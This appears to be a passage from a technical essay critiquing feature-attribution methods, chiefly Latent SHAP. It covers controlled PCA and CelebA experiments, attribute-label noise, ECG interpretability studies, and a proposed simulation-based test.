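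Researchers disagree about whether suppressors deserve credit. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. The wall gets no credit under that rule, but it does under Janzing and colleagues' rule, because setting its brightness changes the output. The association rule makes sense for someone who wants to find the cause of a disease, but the wall matters a great deal to someone who wants to know when the classifier will fail, since repainting it would mislead the classifier.

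Clark and colleagues tested whether pixel attributions distinguish these roles. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, so it could act only as noise or as a suppressor. In the third, it was absent from the training images. The networks trained in the confounded setting clearly relied on the watermark, since their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones.

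They then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance the methods assigned to the watermark's area. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while its role in training, as informative or uninformative, explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to how conspicuous something is in the image.

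Part of this result can be explained without faulting the method. A network from the balanced setting may use the watermark to correct the pixels beneath it, and a network that has never seen a watermark may respond to it because it is new. If so, a method that measures response should highlight the watermark in all three settings. The importance scores also ignore sign, so they can't distinguish evidence for a dog from a correction for noise.

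Their test with inverted colours is harder to dismiss. They changed the encoding so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. For those methods, at least, the arbitrary choice of encoding mattered more than what the network had learned. An analyst can test the effect of a watermark more simply by running the network on the same photograph with and without it.

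## How closely the estimates match known answers, and what errors in the feature map do

Attributions estimated without an inverse are hard to check, because computing the exact attributions usually requires the inverse. Bitton and colleagues therefore tested Latent SHAP on a feature map that has an inverse, which they used only to compute the exact attributions for comparison.

### The controlled test

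The experiment used 1,000 randomly drawn cases, each with eight correlated, normally distributed variables. A case belongs to class 1 if the sum of its first four variables exceeds the sum of its last four. A logistic regression trained on half of the cases classified 98.2% of the other half correctly.

The eight principal components took the place of readable features. Because the test kept all eight, Kernel SHAP could convert every hybrid back into the original variables and run the classifier on it. Its attributions served as the reference. Bitton and colleagues compared each list of estimates $\hat\phi$ with the reference list $\phi$ by cosine similarity,

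$$\cos(\hat\phi, \phi) = \frac{\sum_j \hat\phi_j \phi_j}{\lVert\hat\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With 200 background samples, Latent SHAP averaged 0.93 over the 500 test cases.

A naive baseline performed very poorly. It runs Kernel SHAP on the original variables, then puts the resulting attributions through the principal component formula as if they were the variables' values. For example, suppose two variables have mean zero, the model returns $x_1 - x_2$, and the components are $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$. For the case (2, 3), the output is −1. The model depends only on the second component, so the correct attributions are 0 and −1. Kernel SHAP gives the original variables attributions of 2 and −3, which the formula turns into −0.71 and 3.54, so the second component gets a large positive attribution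 even though it lowered the output.

Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence for Latent SHAP. A linear surrogate would have been a stronger baseline. If the data are normally distributed and there are enough cases, a linear regression of the classifier's output on the components recovers the classifier's weights up to a common factor. Such a surrogate might well have matched the reference as closely as Latent SHAP did.

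The test is also easier than one with a real one-way map would be. The components lose no information, so they are sufficient for the classifier. Principal components of normal data are independent of each other, so a hybrid of two cases is as plausible as a real case, and the marginal and conditional definitions agree. Disputes about impossible inputs or unused features therefore can't arise. The test measures how well the regression works without these complications.

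The experiment would be difficult to repeat exactly. Bitton and colleagues say they drew the entries of the covariance matrix uniformly between 1 and 12, but a matrix made that way is almost never valid, since a covariance can't exceed the geometric mean of the two variances. The software must have altered the matrix, and they don't explain how.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.93 allows

Cosine similarity would miss the shrinkage described earlier, and it depends mostly on the largest attributions. In this invented example, the cosine similarity is 0.93:

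| Feature | True attribution | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Earrings | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Hat | −0.05 | 0.025 |

The estimate for smiling is half what it should be, and the other two estimates have the wrong sign. A reader could still identify the main reason for the prediction, but would be wrong about whether earrings helped or hurt.

Even after rescaling each list to fit the reference as closely as possible, a cosine of 0.93 would leave a root-mean-square error equal to 37% of the typical size of the true attributions, and a cosine of 0.78 would leave 63%. Mean absolute error, which Aas and colleagues used for their conditional estimates, would have been more informative because it includes errors in the attributions' size and is in the units of the model's output.

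### Random noise in the features

Bitton and colleagues then added random noise to the components to imitate an imperfect feature map. When the noise's standard deviation was below 15% of each component's, and the background had more than 100 samples, the mean cosine similarity was between 0.78 and 0.90. Similarity fell more slowly with increasing noise when the background was larger. They conclude that Latent SHAP is faithful when the feature map is "relatively accurate".

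That seems generous, because a feature with 15% noise still has a correlation of 0.99 with the exact feature. If the model were linear, putting the noisy features of the explained case into the exact formula would typically give a cosine similarity of about 0.99. So most of the loss must come from the estimator.

A likely reason is that Latent SHAP relies on distances, and errors in a distance add up over the features. Suppose we scale eight features to a standard deviation of 1 and measure the same case twice, with 15% noise each time. The two measurements will be about 0.6 apart, or about 1.3 apart with 39 features. An exact match then no longer has a distance near zero, so the kernel gives some of its weight to other cases.

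### The celebrity faces

For the test on real data, Bitton and colleagues trained a network with 13 convolutional layers to predict the "attractive" label in CelebA. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.5%. The feature map was a second network of similar design, which detected the other 39 attributes with an F1 score of 82.7%.

Faces that the classifier rated unattractive tended to get small negative attributions for many attributes, and faces it rated attractive tended to get large positive ones for only a few. Most attributes had little or no influence on any given face's rating. The explanations are easy to read, but that doesn't show that they are right, and without an inverse there was no reference to check them against.

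The rankings also depended on the size of the background dataset. For one face, the attribute "high cheekbones" ranked seventh in importance (−0.04) with 50 background photographs but was not in the top nine with 150.

Some instability of this kind is normal for SHAP. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, drawing 100 different backgrounds of each size. Agreement between the resulting variable rankings, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.43 for backgrounds of 100 patients and only 0.64 for 1,000. The most and least important variables changed rank less than those in the middle. The face experiment used backgrounds at the small end of this range or below it. Latent SHAP is probably also more sensitive to the choice of background than ordinary SHAP, because it uses the background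 cases to estimate outputs too.

Bitton and colleagues made one check across many faces, comparing the attributions with each attribute's correlation with the "attractive" label. The two matched well. For instance, heavy makeup correlates positively with the label and raised the score, while being male correlates negatively and lowered it.

But those correlations describe the dataset, not the classifier, and the check can't separate attributes that occur together. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.80 between heavy makeup and lipstick, and of −0.79 between lipstick and being male. The scores of a classifier that responded only to lipstick would therefore correlate strongly with makeup and, negatively, with being male. An explanation that credited all three attributes would pass the check but be wrong about makeup and being male.

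### What the detectors detect

An explanation in terms of "high cheekbones" also assumes that people agree on what high cheekbones are. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 of the photographs independently. These are some of the attributes, with the number of photographs on which the two disagreed:

| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 |
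| --- | --- |
| High cheekbones | 512 |
| Oval face | 466 |
| Attractive | 377 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 |
| Smiling | 141 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 |

They did about as well as chance on high cheekbones. Yet in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019), a small network reproduced CelebA's labels for high cheekbones with 84.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 63.7% for oval faces and 93.1% for blond hair, and an average such as 82.7% does not show that range.

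The labels for high cheekbones must follow some pattern, or no network could learn them. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and the cheekbone labels contradicted each other in only 343. The labellers may have used their own definition or been influenced by something else, such as smiles, which lift the cheeks. In either case, a reader who sees an attribution for "high cheekbones" is unlikely to understand the term as it was used in the detector's training labels.

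Other labels are wrong even for attributes on which people agree. Wu and colleagues examined 12 such attributes and estimated that 43% of the faces labelled bald aren't bald and 57% of those labelled as having a goatee don't have one. *MAAD-Face* (2020) gave a rough estimate of 85% for the overall accuracy of CelebA's labels. The F1 score of 82.7% measures agreement with these labels, not how often the detectors are right.

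Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a model only with concepts that are easier to learn than the model's own task. The 39 attributes meet this standard on average (82.7%, against 78.5% for attractiveness), but some, such as oval face, probably don't.

### How a detector's errors reach the explanation

Random errors in training labels can largely cancel out while a detector learns, as *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* found for a related kind of model. Random errors in the detector's outputs do not cancel in the same way, and they can shift credit between two features that usually occur together.

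Suppose a classifier returns 1 for faces with lipstick and 0 for all others, regardless of other makeup. Half the faces wear lipstick, half wear heavy makeup, and 90% have both or neither, which gives the correlation of 0.80 found in CelebA. The face being explained has both, and the detectors correctly identify both. The table shows the attributions that Latent SHAP would converge to with ordinary photographs and a narrow Gaussian kernel.

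| Detectors | Lipstick | Heavy makeup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both exact | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lipstick wrong 10% of the time, makeup exact | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Lipstick wrong 10% of the time, makeup wrong 12% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

In the middle row, the two features get equal credit because they predict equally well whether the face really has lipstick. The lipstick detector is right 90% of the time, as is the assumption that a face with heavy makeup has lipstick. Making the makeup detector less accurate then improves the explanation. The error rates in the last row are close to those in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, whose detectors were 90.6% accurate for lipstick and 87.9% for heavy makeup. More photographs would not help, because the method converges to these values.

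Systematic errors are worse. A detector may learn to recognize one attribute from another, and photographs of celebrities contain many correlated attributes that make this possible. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) shows a gender classifier trained on CelebA that uses lipstick as a shortcut. *Attributes for Improved Attributes* (2016) describes a network that combines the scores for different attributes to make each more accurate. Its lipstick score rises with the score for heavy makeup and falls with the score for being male, and its heavy makeup score rises with the score for "attractive". Using that detector to explain an attractiveness classifier would be partly circular, because its makeup score already depends in part on its attractiveness score.

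A necklace detector could go wrong without any such design. Wu and colleagues' annotators found no necklace in 56% of the cropped faces that CelebA labels as wearing one, possibly because the original labels came from the full photographs. A detector that receives only the crop can't detect those necklaces, but it can still reduce its training error by responding to whatever tends to accompany them.

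In an extreme case, the necklace detector and the classifier both respond only to lipstick. If "wearing necklace" is the only feature on the list, it gets +0.50 for a face with lipstick and no necklace. Adding lipstick to the list only halves this error. The necklace and lipstick detectors always agree, so a hybrid with one feature and not the other is equally far from faces with both and faces with neither. Latent SHAP therefore estimates the classifier's output for the hybrid as 0.5, and each feature gets +0.25.

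The usual checks would not reveal this. A surrogate based on the false necklace feature predicts the classifier's output perfectly on new photographs, so the feature list appears complete. The detector's accuracy can also mislead. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports that, in an experiment with coloured digits, concept accuracy rose as colour and number coincided more often, because the model could then predict the number from the colour.

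*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) proposes that a concept's detector should depend only on the part of the input needed to identify the concept. An analyst can test this by changing another part of the input. If adding lipstick to a photograph changes the necklace detector's output, the detector's attributions can't be about necklaces alone. Bitton and colleagues tested only independent random noise, so their results don't show how Latent SHAP handles a detector that responds to unrelated parts of the input.

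### Later tests and medical signals

In the 2025 journal version, Malach and colleagues added a second controlled dataset, the dSprites pictures that de Mijolla and colleagues had used to test a generator. Five properties determine each picture, so a list of all five would be enough to reconstruct it. The journal version also applies Latent SHAP to images, language and cybersecurity, including ensembles and large language models, using feature maps with no inverse. These applications show where an analyst could use the method, but they lack the exact reference that the first test used to check the estimates.

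No independent group appears to have replicated the results. No one seems to have published a test of Latent SHAP on electrocardiograms (ECGs) either. ECGs would suit the method well because the models take thousands of voltage samples as input, while cardiologists think in terms of intervals and wave shapes. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, lists saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and concept-based approaches among the methods already in use. It notes that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction if they can't tell whether the model relies on the heart's physiology or on artefacts.

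Most of this work highlights parts of the signal itself. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, gave every sample of the signal a relevance score and compared the averages with clinical guidance on which leads to examine. The two agreed for atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block in two public databases. The comparison resembles the global check on CelebA, because it shows that the explanations fit what doctors already know. Altering the relevant leads and measuring how much the network's output changes would be more informative. *An interpretable multi-scale hybrid attention network (MSHAN) for explainable ECG arrhythmia classification* overlays SHAP values on the waveform and acknowledges that no structured studies with clinicians have yet tested how useful the overlays are.

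Radiuk, Barmak and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the problem of one-way features. They take the activations $A$ of a network's second-to-last layer and the values $B$ that cardiologists' features have for the same recordings, and calculate

$$T = A^{+}B,$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the inverse to matrices that don't have one. This amounts to a linear regression that predicts the readable features from the activations. For one kind of extra heartbeat, the features were an absent P wave, a wide and deformed QRS complex, and a full compensatory pause after the beat.

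The researchers then classified new recordings from the predicted features and compared the results with the network's classifications. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.89 for the recordings and 0.80 for heart MRI scans with 20 features. The published 95% interval for the MRI result, 0.76 to 0.84, looks too narrow for 50 test patients, unless the calculation counted several images from each.

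High agreement is also less surprising than it seems, because features predicted from the network's activations can leak information about its decision. Measuring the features directly on each recording and predicting the network's answer from those measurements would be a stricter test. A cardiologist could not learn from either version how much the absent P wave contributed to a particular diagnosis, and the published version requires access to the network's internals.

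The most direct solution is to give the model the features themselves as input, so that no inverse is needed. *Explainable artificial intelligence identifies and localizes left ventricular scar in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes a model that takes 276 ECG features, so SHAP can run on it without any conversion. For embryo images, Assaf Zaritsky's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University developed DISCOVER, a generator that exaggerates one visual property at a time so that experts can name it. The laboratory checked the interpretations against embryo properties that people already measure, but newly discovered properties can't be checked this way.

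### A test on a map with no inverse

A more convincing test of Latent SHAP would use a feature map that loses information, a model whose workings the testers know, and inputs they can edit exactly. Simulated heart recordings would work. A program can generate a recording from a list of beat times and a level of electrical noise, and can change either without affecting the other.

Suppose the model is a simple rule whose score rises with the irregularity of the rhythm and, as a deliberate flaw, with the noise in the recording. The feature map reports the average heart rate and the irregularity but not the noise. In the simulated population, recordings with fast heart rates tend to be noisier, as they might be when patients are moving, so the heart rate is associated with the score even though it has no effect on it.

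The testers can calculate two reference answers:

1. For the effect of an edit, they change the listed features of a recording, keep its noise and run the rule again. Applying the Shapley formula to these outputs gives the heart rate an attribution of zero.
2. For the association, they simulate a great many recordings for each combination of listed features and average the scores. Using these averages as the outputs of the hybrids gives what Latent SHAP should converge to, and here the heart rate gets credit.

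If Latent SHAP comes close to the association but not to the edit, the estimator works and its attributions are best read as associations. If it comes close to neither, the estimator is inaccurate. Comparing it only with Kernel SHAP would not be enough, even where an inverse exists, because *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) found on synthetic data that LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable to spurious correlations.

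The test uses simulation because it allows exact edits. A generator's edits can have side effects that would make the reference answers wrong. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), for example, changing the makeup on a face sometimes added or removed a beard. A version of the test for language models should replace a feature instead of removing it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the mention of race is deleted, and that stating a different race is more likely to work.

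The testers should report errors in the size and sign of the estimates, and run cohort Shapley and a linear surrogate on the same recordings. They could then make the feature map worse in controlled ways. Adding random errors to the heart rate would repeat the earlier noise test. A beat counter that mistakes electrical noise for extra beats would be a harder and more realistic case, because its errors would depend on that noise, which the feature list leaves out. Once the results for the rule are clear, the testers can replace it with a network trained on the recordings. The same edits would still show what the network responds to, even though nobody wrote its rule.
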